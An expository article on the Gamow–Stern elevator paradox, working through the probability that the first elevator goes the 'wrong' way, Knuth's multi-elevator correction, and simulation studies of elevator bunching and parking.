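# The Gamow–Stern elevator paradox and position-based sampling bias

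## What Gamow and Stern noticed, and why one elevator produces it

The elevator paradox, or Gamow–Stern elevator problem, is a puzzle in probability. For a person waiting near the bottom of a building, the first elevator to arrive is usually going down. Near the top, it is usually going up. Yet over a whole day, as many elevators pass each floor going up as going down. The physicists George Gamow and Marvin Stern published the puzzle in their 1958 book *Puzzle-Math*. For a building with one elevator, a few lines of arithmetic explain it. The explanation depends on the difference between observing the elevator at a random moment and keeping a complete record of its trips. This difference also matters in many problems that don't involve elevators.

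### The story from Convair

Gamow was a physics professor at the University of Colorado and a popular science writer. He spent the summer of 1956 in San Diego as a consultant to Convair, a maker of military aircraft, where Stern was technical assistant to the vice president. The two men had offices on different floors and visited each other often. In April 1958 a book reviewer in Caltech's magazine, *Engineering and Science*, repeated their complaint that the first elevator to arrive was nearly always going the wrong way, whichever of them was making the visit. The reviewer supposed that everybody had noticed this, and that most people swore a little and forgot about it. Gamow and Stern included the elevator problem in a book of about thirty puzzles told as short stories, where it appears on page 59.

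Gamow and Stern both kept records, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians found out why waiting for the elevator takes forever*. Gamow, on a low floor, found that the first elevator to arrive was going down five times out of six, while Stern, on a high floor, found that it was going up just as often. They joked that someone must be building new elevators on the roof and sending them down to the basement for storage.

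The joke fits only Gamow's record, since Stern's requires elevators to travel the other way. Pulver (1990), in *The Ups and Downs of Elevator Probability*, accounted for Stern's by imagining a factory in the basement and helicopters that carry the finished elevators off the roof. Anyone who took both records at face value would have to put the factory between the two offices, with elevators leaving it in both directions and never coming back, which neither man could have worked out from his own record alone.

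Accounts of the building differ. Weisstein's *Elevator Paradox* describes seven floors, with Gamow on the second and Stern on the sixth. *The generalised Gamow-Stern problem* (De and Sen, 1996), which cites a 1960 edition of the book, and the textbook problem *Gamow, Stern, and Elevators* describe the same layout. The Scientific American article describes six floors, with the offices on the second and fifth. Seven floors is much more likely, because a second-floor office would then give exactly the five in six that everyone reports, while in a six-floor building it would give four in five. The discrepancy may come from translation. The Scientific American article first appeared in German, and Germans usually start numbering above the ground floor, so the sixth floor of a seven-floor American building would become the fifth of six. That would explain Stern's office and the height of the building,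 but by the same rule Gamow's office should have moved to the first floor.

The figure of five in six deserves some caution. None of these retellings gives the number of rides the two men logged, and a short tally would be unlikely to match the theoretical value exactly for both of them. The figure may be a rounded count, or the calculated answer may have replaced the observed one in the retelling.

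### The ideal elevator

The calculation assumes an ideal elevator, which runs without pause between the bottom floor and the top at constant speed. A cycle is one full trip from the bottom floor to the top and back, and at a random moment the elevator is equally likely to be at any point of its cycle. In a 1969 paper, the computer scientist Donald Knuth made similar assumptions about a system "which everyone knows does not exist" (quoted in a blog post, *The Gamow-Stern Elevator Puzzle*, 2011). Knuth was correcting what Gamow and Stern had claimed about several elevators, but they were right about one elevator.

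Number the floors from 1 to b, and suppose that the observer is on floor a. Let p stand for the share of the building's height that lies below the observer:

p = (a − 1)/(b − 1)

A pass is any arrival of the elevator at the observer's floor, whether it is going up or down. What is the chance that the first pass is downward?

It helps to see that the elevator's direction at the moment the observer walks up makes no difference. If the elevator is somewhere above, it may be descending already, or it may still be climbing and have to turn round at the top. Either way it reaches the observer from above, going down. By the same reasoning an elevator anywhere below arrives going up. So the only thing that matters is which side of the observer the elevator is on, and an ideal elevator divides its time between the two sides in proportion to their height. There are b − a intervals between floors above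 the observer and a − 1 below, so

chance that the first pass is downward = (b − a)/(b − 1) = 1 − p

and the chance that it is upward is p. Gamow, on floor 2 of 7, has p = 1/6 and meets a downward elevator first with probability 5/6. For Stern on floor 6, p is 5/6 and the odds reverse. Pulver works the case of a 20-storey building, where someone on the 4th floor has 3 floors below and 16 above, and so meets a downward elevator first with probability 16/19. In IMA's *Elevator puzzle* a Mr Smith on the 13th floor of 15 complains that the elevator is nearly always going up when he wants to go home. It is above him only 2/14 of the time, so he is right in six cases out of seven.

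Weisstein gets the same answer by counting floors, since five of the six floors other than Gamow's are above his. In each cycle, a moving elevator reaches the top and bottom floors once and every floor between them twice, but it covers the intervals between floors evenly. Counting floors still works because the number of other floors on each side of Gamow's equals the number of intervals on that side.

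Scientific American describes a 30-storey building whose elevator takes a minute per floor and runs on an hourly timetable, and concludes that the first elevator to reach the second floor will be going down in 29 cases out of 30. This is off by one, an easy mistake to make, because thirty floors have only 29 intervals between them. The cycle therefore takes 58 minutes, and the answer is 28 in 29. An hourly cycle needs 31 levels, such as thirty storeys above a lobby.

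The result still holds if the elevator stops at every floor for the same length of time. The time from an upward arrival at the observer's floor to the next downward arrival then contains 2(b − a) stops and 2(b − a) trips between neighbouring floors, while the time from a downward arrival to the next upward one contains 2(a − 1) of each, so the proportions are the same as before. *Stern, Gamow, and the Shabbat Elevator Effect* (Georgiou, 2024) describes the Shabbat elevator, which stops at every floor automatically so that observant Jews need not press a button on the Sabbath. A Shabbat elevator that ran up and down with equal stops would follow the formula. An elevator that waits for calls, and rests on one floor between them, need not follow it.

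The assumption that the observer arrives at a time unrelated to the elevator's position is harder to relax. Someone who has learned the timetable can walk out just before an upward pass every time, and the paradox disappears for that person.

### A twelve-minute timetable

If the elevator in the seven-floor building takes one minute to travel between adjacent floors, it leaves floor 1 at minute 0, reaches floor 7 at minute 6 and returns to floor 1 at minute 12, when the cycle starts again.

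| Floor | Passes going up | Passes going down | Wait from up pass to down pass | Wait from down pass to up pass | Chance that the first pass is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | minute 1 | minute 11 | 10 min | 2 min | 5/6 |
| 3 | minute 2 | minute 10 | 8 min | 4 min | 2/3 |
| 4 | minute 3 | minute 9 | 6 min | 6 min | 1/2 |
| 5 | minute 4 | minute 8 | 4 min | 8 min | 1/3 |
| 6 | minute 5 | minute 7 | 2 min | 10 min | 1/6 |

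On Gamow's floor the elevator goes up at minute 1, comes down at minute 11 and goes up again at minute 13. If he steps out of his office in the ten minutes after it goes up, the next elevator he sees will be going down. He will see one going up first only if he steps out in the two minutes when the elevator is traveling to floor 1 and back. He therefore meets a downward elevator first 10 times in 12.

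Now suppose that someone sits by the doors for an eight-hour day and records each time the elevator passes. It makes 40 cycles, passing 40 times going up and 40 times going down. The totals are equal because an elevator that has gone up past a floor must come down past it before it can go up past it again. But Gamow might have appeared during any of the day's 480 minutes, and for 400 of them the next pass is downward. His five in six is therefore consistent with the equal totals.

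Pass sampling means recording every pass, or drawing one at random from the full record, so each pass counts equally. Time sampling means arriving at a random moment and recording only the next pass, so a pass counts in proportion to the time since the previous one. On floor 2, that time is ten minutes for a downward pass and two minutes for an upward pass, so someone who arrives at a random moment is five times as likely to record a downward pass.

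Gamow would have missed the effect if he had stayed to record the first two passes on every visit. Because the directions alternate, he would have written down one up and one down each time. The bias is only in their order. On floor 2, the elevator passes going down first and then up on five visits in six.

The timetable also helps distinguish the effect from selective memory. People do remember irritating waits better than convenient ones, and Scientific American mentions that explanation and Murphy's law (anything that can go wrong will) before setting them aside. But selective memory would affect people on any floor, whereas the timetable predicts an even split on floor 4 and imbalances of equal size and opposite direction on floors 2 and 6. The two men reported the pattern predicted for floors 2 and 6. Their figures cannot test the prediction for floor 4, but a third colleague there could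 have done so.

### The link to waiting for a bus

Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, in which a random moment is more likely to fall in a longer interval, in proportion to its length. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) illustrates this with a dart that lands at random on a line cut into pieces. The dart is x times as likely to land in a piece of length x as in a piece of length one. On floor 2, a random arrival corresponds to the dart, and the pieces are intervals of ten minutes and two minutes.

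The waiting-time paradox, or inspection paradox, is usually illustrated with a bus stop. If buses come every ten minutes on average, but irregularly, passengers wait longer on average than the five minutes they might expect, because more of them arrive during long gaps than during short ones. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) describes the passenger as landing at a uniformly random point inside a gap whose length already reflects this bias. Renewal theory, the branch of probability behind that treatment, usually takes the gaps to be independent random quantities. The elevator's gaps alternate between two fixed lengths, but the effect requires only that the gaps are unequal and that the passenger arrives at a random moment.

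For Gamow the sum is short. With probability 10/12 he arrives in the ten-minute gap and waits five minutes on average for the first pass. With probability 2/12 he arrives in the two-minute gap and waits one. His mean wait for the first pass, in either direction, is

(10² + 2²)/(2 × 12) = 104/24, or about 4.3 minutes.

On floor 4, where both gaps are six minutes, the mean wait is three minutes. The elevator passes both floors twice every twelve minutes, so the difference in mean wait comes entirely from the uneven gaps on the other floor.

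In *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) the word "paradox" is kept for something stronger. Any variation in the gaps pushes the mean wait above half the mean gap, but the real surprise comes when the mean wait exceeds the mean gap itself. Buses that arrive completely at random, in what mathematicians call a Poisson process, are on the border, with the two exactly equal. A single ideal elevator never gets as far as the border. If its cycle lasts T minutes, the mean gap between passes is T/2, and the mean wait for the first pass is

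(T/2) × [p² + (1 − p)²]

On every floor between the bottom and the top, the bracket is less than 1. For Gamow it is 13/18, so a mean gap of 6 minutes becomes the 4.3 minutes found above. Near the ends of a very tall building, the bracket gets close to 1.

As a waiting problem, then, the elevator is a mild case, but it differs from the bus stop in that each gap is tied to a direction. At the bus stop, long and short gaps both end with a bus, so length bias changes only how long people wait. On floor 2, the long gap always ends with an elevator going down and the short gap always ends with one going up, so a bias toward long gaps becomes a bias toward one direction. Buses that shuttle back and forth along a single route can produce the same bias, and De and Sen compare the side from which the elevator comes with the side from which a bus comes to a stop along its route.

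None of this makes Gamow wait longer for an elevator he can use. The elevator passes floor 2 going up exactly every 12 minutes, so the mean wait for an upward pass is 6 minutes. The same mean applies to either direction on every floor from 2 to 6. Five times in six, Gamow waits an average of 5 minutes, sees the elevator go down, and waits 2 more minutes for it to come back, for a total of 7. One time in six, he waits an average of 1 minute and gets in. The overall average is (5 × 7 + 1 × 1)/6, which is again 6 minutes.

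A colleague on floor 4 who wants to go up also waits 6 minutes on average, but sees an elevator leave in the wrong direction only half the time. Gamow has more reason to be annoyed, but he doesn't wait any longer. He could even ride the downward elevator to floor 1 and back up without losing any time, since it is the same elevator he would otherwise wait for.

### When the elevator is really going the wrong way

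The formula gives the direction of the first elevator, but whether that direction is wrong depends on where the passenger is going. Gamow is near the bottom and wants to go up to Stern. Stern is near the top and wants to come down. Pulver waits on the 4th floor to go up and on the 17th to go down, and Mr Smith, two floors from the top, wants to go home. Each of them wants to travel into the larger part of the building, where the elevator most probably is, and an elevator coming from there is travelling in the opposite direction.

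If Gamow were leaving for lunch, the first elevator would be going down, the direction he wanted, five times in six. In a building where everyone is heading for the street, the first elevator to arrive is going the wrong way with probability p, which is higher on higher floors, so tenants near the top have the most reason to complain.

For a fairer measure, suppose that the passenger's destination is equally likely to be any of the other floors. It then lies below with probability p and above with probability 1 − p. The first elevator goes the wrong way exactly when it and the destination are on the same side of the passenger: an elevator from below is going up, which is no use to someone who wants to go down, and likewise from above. Both are below with probability p × p, and both are above with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So

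chance that the first elevator goes the wrong way = p² + (1 − p)²

This is the bracketed expression in the formula for the mean wait. On the floors where passengers wait longest for any elevator, the first to arrive is also most often useless to them.

| Floor | Going to floor 1 | Going to floor 7 | Going to a random other floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 13/18 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
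| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 13/18 |

Each entry is the chance that the first elevator goes the wrong way. For a random destination, the chance on floor 2 drops from Gamow's 5/6 to 13/18, about 72 per cent. The chance is exactly 1/2 on the middle floor and above 1/2 on every other floor except the top and bottom, since p² + (1 − p)² has its minimum at p = 1/2. On the top and bottom floors it is zero, because every elevator that arrives there turns round and leaves in the only direction the passenger can go.

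Passengers with no habitual destination also have some reason to feel that the elevator usually goes the wrong way, though less reason than Gamow and Stern had. Averaged over floors 2 to 6, the first elevator to arrive goes the wrong way 11 times in 18, or about 61 per cent of the time. In a very tall building, the average approaches two thirds.

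## Several independent elevators: Knuth's correction

Gamow and Stern wrote that with several elevators the "situation will, of course, remain the same". Knuth quoted that sentence in 1969 to contradict it, in a passage that *The Gamow-Stern Elevator Puzzle* reproduces. He remarked that nearly every published example of faulty reasoning comes with "of course" or an equivalent. He calculated that with two elevators, the first to reach Gamow's floor is going down with probability 13/18 (about 72 per cent), not 5/6 (about 83 per cent). As the number of elevators grows, the probability approaches 1/2.

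Knuth's paper "The Gamow-Stern Elevator Problem" appeared in the *Journal of Recreational Mathematics* and is also chapter 12 of his book *Selected Papers on Fun and Games* (2011). It models several ideal elevators that travel at the same speed. The elevators are independent, so knowing where one is in its cycle does not help predict where the others are.

When there are several elevators, the first to arrive is going down less than five times in six, because arriving first makes an elevator more likely to have been below Gamow when the wait began. In the seven-floor building, where an elevator takes a minute per floor, one below him is at most two minutes away, while one above him may be ten minutes away. Gamow and Stern's mistake is understandable, since each elevator, taken alone, has a five in six chance of going down when it next reaches floor 2, and all are equally likely to arrive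 first.

### Two elevators, case by case

With two elevators, there are three cases. Both are above Gamow with probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, and the first to arrive is then going down. Both are below him with probability 1/36, and the first to arrive is then going up. In the remaining 10/36 of cases, one elevator is above him and one is below.

In that mixed case the elevator below will arrive at some moment in the next two minutes, and after one minute on average. The elevator above is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten. The chance that it gets there before the other is therefore 1/10, and

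chance that the first pass is downward = 25/36 + (10/36 × 1/10) = 26/36 = 13/18.

Gamow and Stern's answer requires counting half of the mixed cases as downward, since 25/36 + 5/36 = 5/6. Their "of course" therefore amounts to assuming that two elevators on opposite sides of the observer are equally likely to reach him first. That would be reasonable on floor 4, but on floor 2 the elevator from below arrives first nine times in ten.

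With a second elevator, the advice that Gamow could ride the downward elevator to floor 1 and back without losing time is also not quite right. A downward elevator comes first in 26 of the 36 cases, and he loses time in only one of them, when the other elevator is already below him and will come up sooner than the one he boarded.

### Any number of elevators

Listing the cases is tedious with three elevators and impractical with ten. Knuth avoids listing them by dividing the elevator's route into two parts, and IMA uses the same division for Mr Smith on the 13th floor.

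An elevator takes two minutes to go from Gamow's floor, floor 2, to the bottom and back. During the first two minutes of his wait, an elevator can reach him from two stretches of its route. If it is between leaving floor 2 on the way down and returning from floor 1 when he begins to wait, it arrives going up, and if it is on its way down from floor 4 to floor 2, it arrives going down. Both stretches take two minutes, and for every position on one there is a position on the other with the same wait. So an elevator that arrives at any given moment in those two minutes is as likely to be going up as down.

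Together the two stretches take up 4 of the 12 minutes in the cycle. Knuth called them the unbiased portion of the route. If at least one elevator is in this portion, it will arrive before any elevator outside it, and the first to arrive is equally likely to be going up or down. If no elevator is there, the first to arrive must be going down, because an elevator more than two minutes away can only come from above.

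The general case, for an observer in the lower half of the building (p up to 1/2), goes the same way. If a cycle lasts T minutes, the trip to the bottom and back takes pT minutes, and each elevator makes its first pass within that time with probability 2p. All n elevators fail to do so with probability (1 − 2p)^n, since they are independent. Adding half of the remaining probability gives

chance that the first pass is downward = (1 − 2p)^n + ½[1 − (1 − 2p)^n] = ½ + ½(1 − 2p)^n.

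With n = 1 this reduces to 1 − p, the result for one elevator. With n = 2 and p = 1/6 it gives Knuth's 13/18. In the upper half of the building up and down change places, and p gives way to 1 − p. Knuth put both halves into one formula by using an absolute value:

chance that the first pass is downward = ½ + ½(1 − 2p)|1 − 2p|^(n − 1).

For Mr Smith, the unbiased portion runs from floor 9 up to floor 15 and back down to floor 13, which is 8 of the 28 floor-to-floor trips in a cycle. With one elevator, he has a 14 per cent chance that the first to arrive will take him home. A second elevator raises that chance to about 24 per cent.

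The same reasoning gives the mean wait for the first pass in either direction:

T/(2(n + 1)) × [1 + (1 − 2p)^(n + 1)].

| Elevators | Floor 2 of 7: chance first pass is down | Floor 2 of 7: mean wait for first pass | Floor 3 of 7: chance first pass is down | Floor 2 of 50: chance first pass is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 4.3 min | 0.667 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.722 | 2.6 min | 0.556 | 0.960 |
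| 3 | 0.648 | 1.8 min | 0.519 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.566 | 1.1 min | 0.502 | 0.906 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.6 min | 0.500 | 0.830 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.3 min | 0.500 | 0.717 |

The last column is a reason for some caution about the limit of 1/2. According to *The Gamow-Stern Elevator Puzzle*, a few elevators change the probability only slightly, while 20 or more bring it very close to 1/2 on every floor except the top and bottom. Neither claim holds in general. In Gamow's building, adding a second elevator removes a third of the excess over 1/2. In a 50-storey building with 20 elevators, someone on the second floor still sees a downward elevator first on 72 per cent of visits, and bringing that figure within one percentage point of 1/2 would take 94 elevators.

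The size of the bias depends roughly on the expected number of elevators below the observer, n × p. With ten elevators, this is 1.7 for Gamow but only 0.2 on the second floor of a 50-floor building, where on most visits every elevator is above the observer and the first to arrive is going down. In a very tall building with as many independent elevators as floors, the first elevator to reach the second floor would still be going down about 57 per cent of the time.

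The formula also applies to trains, or to the buses that De and Sen mention, if they run back and forth along one route at a steady speed and follow no common timetable. If someone lives beside the railway between Chicago and Los Angeles, at a point with three times as much track on one side as on the other, then p = 1/4. With a single train, the first to pass comes from the longer side with probability 0.75. Two trains reduce this to 0.625, and three to about 0.56, because each additional train halves the excess over 1/2 at this spot.

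### Watching one door

With many elevators, the first to arrive is almost as likely to be going up as down, yet each individual elevator keeps its original bias. If Gamow watches only one door, the next elevator to appear there will be going down five times in six, however many others the building has. If he watches all the doors and there are ten, the first elevator to arrive will be going down barely more than half the time. *The Gamow-Stern Elevator Puzzle* calls this even more paradoxical than the original observation.

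Suppose that the building has two elevators, A and B, and that Gamow makes 36 visits which happen to match the probabilities exactly. If he always stays until A has come, he records it going down on 30 of the 36. Now divide the visits by which elevator came first:

| | Visits | A going down | A going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A arrives before B | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| A arrives after B | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| All visits | 36 | 30 | 6 |

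A arrives first on five of its six upward passes. When it arrives second, it is nearly always going down, but a passenger who records only the first arrival misses those passes. The figures for B are the same. The 5/6 and the 13/18 don't conflict, because 5/6 is the share of all passes that go down and 13/18 is the share of first arrivals that do.

The table is lopsided because taking the earliest of several arrivals favours short waits. With one elevator, Gamow can wait up to ten minutes. Waits shorter than two minutes are equally likely to end with an elevator going up or down, but longer waits always end with one going down, and these cause all of the bias. With ten elevators, he waits longer than two minutes on fewer than 2 per cent of visits, so little of the bias remains.

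With more than one elevator, Gamow is still doing time sampling, and pass sampling would still give equal numbers up and down, but the gaps between passes change. With one elevator, the gap was ten minutes before a downward pass and two before an upward one. With two independent elevators, counting passes at all doors together, the gaps average about 4.3 and 1.7 minutes, respectively. As the number of elevators increases, the two averages get closer, and so do the results of time sampling and pass sampling.

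Adding elevators shortens Gamow's wait more than it improves the chance that the first elevator he sees is going up. With n elevators, his mean wait for one going up is 12/(n + 1) minutes, so a second elevator reduces it from 6 minutes to 4, and a third reduces it to 3. Even with three elevators, the first one he sees is going down on nearly two visits in three.

Passengers whose destination is equally likely to be any other floor do a little better. For them, the chance that the first of n elevators goes the wrong way is ½ + ½|1 − 2p|^(n + 1). On floor 2, this chance is 13/18 with one elevator, the same as Gamow's with two. The match follows from the two formulas, since in the lower half of the building such a passenger always has the same chance as a top-bound passenger with one more elevator.

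### Simulations and retellings

A few lines of code can check the algebra. The popular mathematics writer Paul Nahin included the puzzle in *Digital Dice* (2008) as one of 21 problems to be solved by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a random process many times and counts the results. *digital_dice*, a collection of the book's programs, includes a script for it. Such a simulation only needs to place each elevator at a random point in its cycle, calculate how long each will take to reach floor 2, and record the direction of the first to arrive.

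With two elevators, an estimate from 100 trials would typically be off by four or five percentage points. Since 5/6 and 13/18 are eleven points apart, even a run that short will usually show that Gamow and Stern were wrong. With a million trials, the typical error would be below 0.05 points.

Knuth's correction gives one more reason to suspect that the five in six came from the calculation and not from the log. The reviewer in Caltech's magazine described Gamow and Stern as heavy users of "the elevators", in the plural. If the Convair building had two or more that ran independently, Gamow should have seen a downward elevator first on about 72 per cent of his visits, or fewer. The plural may be only a manner of speaking, though, and real elevators are never ideal.

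Knuth's correction reached a wider public through Martin Gardner, who wrote Scientific American's recreational mathematics column for many years. Weisstein refers readers to the chapter on elevators in Gardner's 1986 collection *Knotted Doughnuts*. Pulver cites two pages of the February 1973 Scientific American under Knuth's name, but they are probably from Gardner's column.

Summaries of this correction often contain errors. Pulver gives 1/2 as the limiting probability that the first elevator will stop on a given floor, but it is the limiting probability that the first elevator will be going in a given direction. Weisstein writes that Gamow and Stern's analysis "turns out to be incorrect", which is too sweeping, because Knuth accepted their result for one elevator.

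The recent Scientific American article doesn't mention Knuth. It says that several elevators make the calculation much more complicated but that "the trend remains the same", with the elevator going the wrong way most of the time. This is true for Gamow and Stern's journeys in Knuth's model, since the probability stays above 1/2 for any finite number of elevators. But with ten elevators in a seven-floor building, the split is 51 to 49, which nobody would notice without keeping a very long record.

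All of these figures assume that the elevators move independently. If two elevators always travelled side by side, Gamow and Stern's sentence would be correct and Gamow's probability would again be five in six. *The Gamow-Stern Elevator Puzzle* quotes Knuth's warning about the phrase "of course", then uses the phrase itself when it assumes that the elevators travel independently.

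## Elevators that park, bunch or keep even spacing

Knuth's calculation assumes that elevators move continuously, at constant speed and independently of one another. Real elevators wait for calls, often stop more in one direction than the other, and serve the same passengers as the elevators beside them. On floor 2 of a seven-floor building, some of these differences hardly change the bias toward downward elevators, while others remove it, restore it in full or reverse it.

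Uneven speed matters least. In an evening rush, an elevator might stop for a minute on every floor on the way down, including the top and bottom floors, and not stop on the way up. Its cycle would then take 19 minutes instead of 12. The probability that the first elevator to reach Gamow is going down would be 15/19 (79 per cent), or 16/19 (84 per cent) if he counts one already standing at his floor when he walks up. Without the stops, it is 83 per cent.

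### Waiting at the ground floor

According to *Applications of polling systems* (2014), each idle elevator should return to a home floor, which makes elevators harder to model. *Optimal Parking of Idle Elevators under Myopic and State-Dependent Policies* (2006) says that always parking on the same floor is common but not optimal.

Suppose that a building's only elevator waits at the ground floor for a share q of the time and behaves like an ideal elevator for the rest. If Gamow finds it waiting, it comes from below. If he finds it moving, it comes from below with probability p, as before. So

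chance that the first elevator arrives from below = q + (1 − q)p.

If the elevator is idle half the time, it reaches floor 2 from below with probability 1/2 + 1/12, or 0.583, which reverses the original bias there. The two directions are equally likely when it is idle 40% of the time (q = 0.4). On Stern's floor, the same parking rule strengthens the original bias. With the elevator idle half the time, it arrives from below on 11 visits in 12, up from 10 in 12.

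But the elevator no longer always leaves in the direction it was travelling when it arrived. An ideal elevator that reaches floor 6 from below continues to floor 7. One that has been waiting at the ground floor climbs to floor 6 because Stern pressed the button, and it can take him straight down. With q = 1/2, the elevator comes to Stern from below on 11 visits in 12 but goes the wrong way for him on only 5 in 12. It also goes the wrong way for Gamow on 5 visits in 12, half as often as before. The floor where the elevator waits doesn't affect these two figures, but it does affect how often the elevator arrives from above or below. If it waited on floor 4, it would reach Gamow from above on 11 visits in 12.

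Parking can even make the totals in the full record unequal. An elevator that comes up from the ground floor, collects someone on floor 2 and takes them back down has arrived from below and left downward. If it made only such trips, every arrival on floor 2 would be from below, even though the elevator would travel up and down between the two floors equally often.

The value of q depends on traffic. Tanida (2021), in *Dynamic behavior of elevators under random inflow of passengers*, simulated one elevator serving ten floors above the ground floor. Passengers appeared at random and all went down to leave the building. The elevator took one time step to travel a floor and ten steps for each stop. When fewer than about 0.03 passengers appeared per step in the whole building, it usually answered a single call per trip and then waited at the bottom. Above about 0.05 passengers per step, it went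 up and down continuously. In the heaviest traffic, it spent only 10 of every 130 steps at the ground floor, letting people out.

Parking has a greater effect with several elevators. If three elevators each spend half their time at the ground floor, independently, then on seven visits in eight at least one is there and can reach Gamow in a minute.

### Wrong-way elevators that don't stop

Gamow's complaint also makes sense only if elevators going the wrong way stop at his floor or he can tell when they pass. Whether they stop depends on the controls. In *The History of Lift Traffic Control*, Barney describes several kinds of collective control, in which an elevator answers calls in the order it reaches the floors, not the order people made them. The simplest kind has a single button on each floor, so an elevator going down stops for anyone who has pressed it, including someone who wants to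 go up.

Under full collective control, each floor between the top and bottom has an up button and a down button, and an elevator stops only for calls in its direction of travel. If Gamow presses the up button, a descending elevator passes him with its doors closed, unless someone inside is getting out at floor 2 or someone beside him has pressed the down button. *Multicar Dispatching* lists stopping only for a call among the accepted rules of elevator behaviour. The first elevator to pass floor 2 may still be going down five times in six, but the first to open its doors is usually going up. Gamow would notice the bias only if he watched an indicator showing the elevator's position.

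This makes the Convair story a little puzzling. *Elevator controller*, a US patent from the 1930s, already describes separate up and down buttons, so they were available long before 1956. Yet in *Gamow, Stern, and Elevators*, the elevators that stopped on the two men's floors were going the wrong way about five times in six. Perhaps the building had single buttons, or perhaps the men were watching an indicator and the retelling mistakenly said the elevators stopped when they only passed.

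Barney also describes a system for car parks and blocks of flats, where few people travel between upper floors. Each upper floor has one button, which the controls treat as a call to go down. An elevator going up stops only to let passengers out. In such a building, the controls rather than sampling would make nearly every elevator that stopped for Gamow go the wrong way and nearly every one that stopped for Stern go the right way.

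In many newer buildings, passengers enter their destination before they board, and the system assigns each of them an elevator. Barney calls this hall call allocation. Passengers then have little reason to care which elevator arrives first.

### Elevators that move together

Elevators in lockstep act as one, so Gamow's probability stays at 5/6 however many there are. The same is true of two ideal elevators that follow each other round the 12-minute cycle less than two minutes apart. Both go down past floor 2 before either comes back up, so the order of passes is down, down, up, up. The next pass is upward only for someone who arrives between the second downward pass and the second upward one. The same elevator makes both of those passes, two minutes apart, so the chance that the first pass is downward is still 10/12, or 5/6.

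If the elevators are between two and six minutes apart, the first has come back up before the second goes down. The next elevator to pass is then going up for four minutes in every 12, so the chance that it is going down drops to 2/3. Two independent elevators are less than two minutes apart a third of the time. Knuth's 13/18 is the average of the two cases, weighted by how often each occurs.

Real elevators can bunch for the same reason buses do. The elevator in front stops for most of the waiting passengers, so the one behind has few left to collect and catches up. Elevators can overtake each other, but whichever is behind still has fewer stops to make.

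Physicists have studied this with simulations. None of the studies below records the direction of the first elevator to reach a given floor, so what they imply for Gamow is inferred from how the elevators move.

In *Synchronization effects in the dynamical behavior of elevators* (1994), Pöschel and Gallas simulated an evening rush, mostly with ten elevators and 50 floors. Each elevator could hold 20 people, and everyone was going to the ground floor. In light traffic the elevators moved independently. At about three times that load, close to the point where queues began to grow without limit, many reached the ground floor together, with long gaps between groups. When full elevators skipped calls, the elevators bunched only over a narrow range of loads.

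The morning rush gives a similar result. *When Will an Elevator Arrive?* (Feng and Redner, 2020) models people arriving in a lobby at random and travelling to random floors, in buildings with two, three or six elevators. Clustering appeared once arrivals reached about 90 per cent of the highest rate the elevators could handle. At 80 per cent there were hints of clustering with two or three elevators, but not with six.

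Feng and Redner explain the difference with a simplified argument that leaves out chance. If k elevators are in the lobby together, they will all leave again only if the waiting crowd is too large for k − 1 of them. For a bunch to persist, the arrival rate must therefore exceed (k − 1)/k of the maximum, which is 50 per cent for two elevators and 83 per cent for six. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that a bunch will form.

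Elevators can bunch without filling up. Tanida's 2021 paper simulated two elevators with room for 10,000 people each, and they arrived together more often as traffic increased, until the effect levelled off at a traffic level of about 0.3 passengers per step. The elevators affect each other because they share passengers. Tanida (2022), in *The synchronization of elevators when not all passengers will ride the first-arriving elevator*, made some passengers wait for one particular elevator. When all passengers did so, the two elevators moved independently. In heavy traffic, the elevators moved together if at least about 30 per cent of passengers took whichever came first.

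In busy periods, Gamow and Stern's original claim may be closer to the truth than Knuth's correction of it. In very quiet periods, the elevators are often idle. Knuth's assumptions fit best between these extremes, and that range may be narrow. In Tanida's 2021 simulation, two elevators often waited at the bottom when there were 0.02 passengers per step, ran continuously at 0.1 and were already arriving together at 0.2.

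The inference is also limited because everyone in the evening simulations is going down, whereas Gamow wanted to go up, probably at a quieter time of day.

### Elevators at equal intervals

In heavy traffic, whether elevators bunch can depend on how long they stop at each floor. Tarama and Tanida (2026), in *Effective attractive and repulsive interactions behind lift synchronization*, simulated two elevators serving ten upper floors in an evening rush, varying the traffic and the length of each stop. With little traffic, the elevators moved independently. With heavy traffic, they bunched when stops lasted nine time steps or more, but tended to leave the ground floor about half a round trip apart when stops were short. The pattern changed at stops of about seven steps, and near that length the elevators could switch between the two.

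Tarama and Tanida estimated from the simulated movements how each elevator affected the other. When both elevators were descending, they drew together, as buses do. At other times they tended to separate, probably because of how passengers' calls were assigned. If both elevators are at the bottom and one starts up to answer a call, it can usually reach any new caller sooner too, so the other stays where it is. Long stops prolong the descent, which gives the elevators more time to draw together.

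This may help reconcile two accounts of a common control method that assigns each call to the nearest suitable elevator. Barney writes that the method should spread elevators around the building, while *Submodular Function Maximization for Group Elevator Scheduling* (2017) reports that it usually makes them bunch. Tarama and Tanida's rule produced both spreading and bunching, although it used expected arrival time instead of distance.

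For Gamow, even spacing is quite different from independence. With n ideal elevators at equal intervals, one passes floor 2 going down every 12/n minutes, and each comes back up two minutes later. With two elevators, a downward pass comes every six minutes and an upward pass follows it by two minutes, so the next pass is upward a third of the time. With five, a downward pass comes every 2.4 minutes, and the next pass is upward for 2 of those 2.4 minutes. In general,

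chance that the first pass is upward = the fractional part of np,

that is, what remains of np after removing the whole number. If nothing remains, upward and downward elevators arrive together.

The table gives the chance that the first elevator to reach floor 2 of 7 is going down.

| Elevators | In lockstep | Independent | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.722 | 0.667 |
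| 3 | 0.833 | 0.648 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 0.599 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.566 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.544 | both arrive together |
| 7 | 0.833 | 0.529 | 0.833 |

With three evenly spaced elevators, the bias disappears, and with five it reverses. With seven, the probability returns to the original 5/6, and the pattern repeats as more are added. Knuth's limit of 1/2 therefore requires the elevators to be independent as well as numerous.

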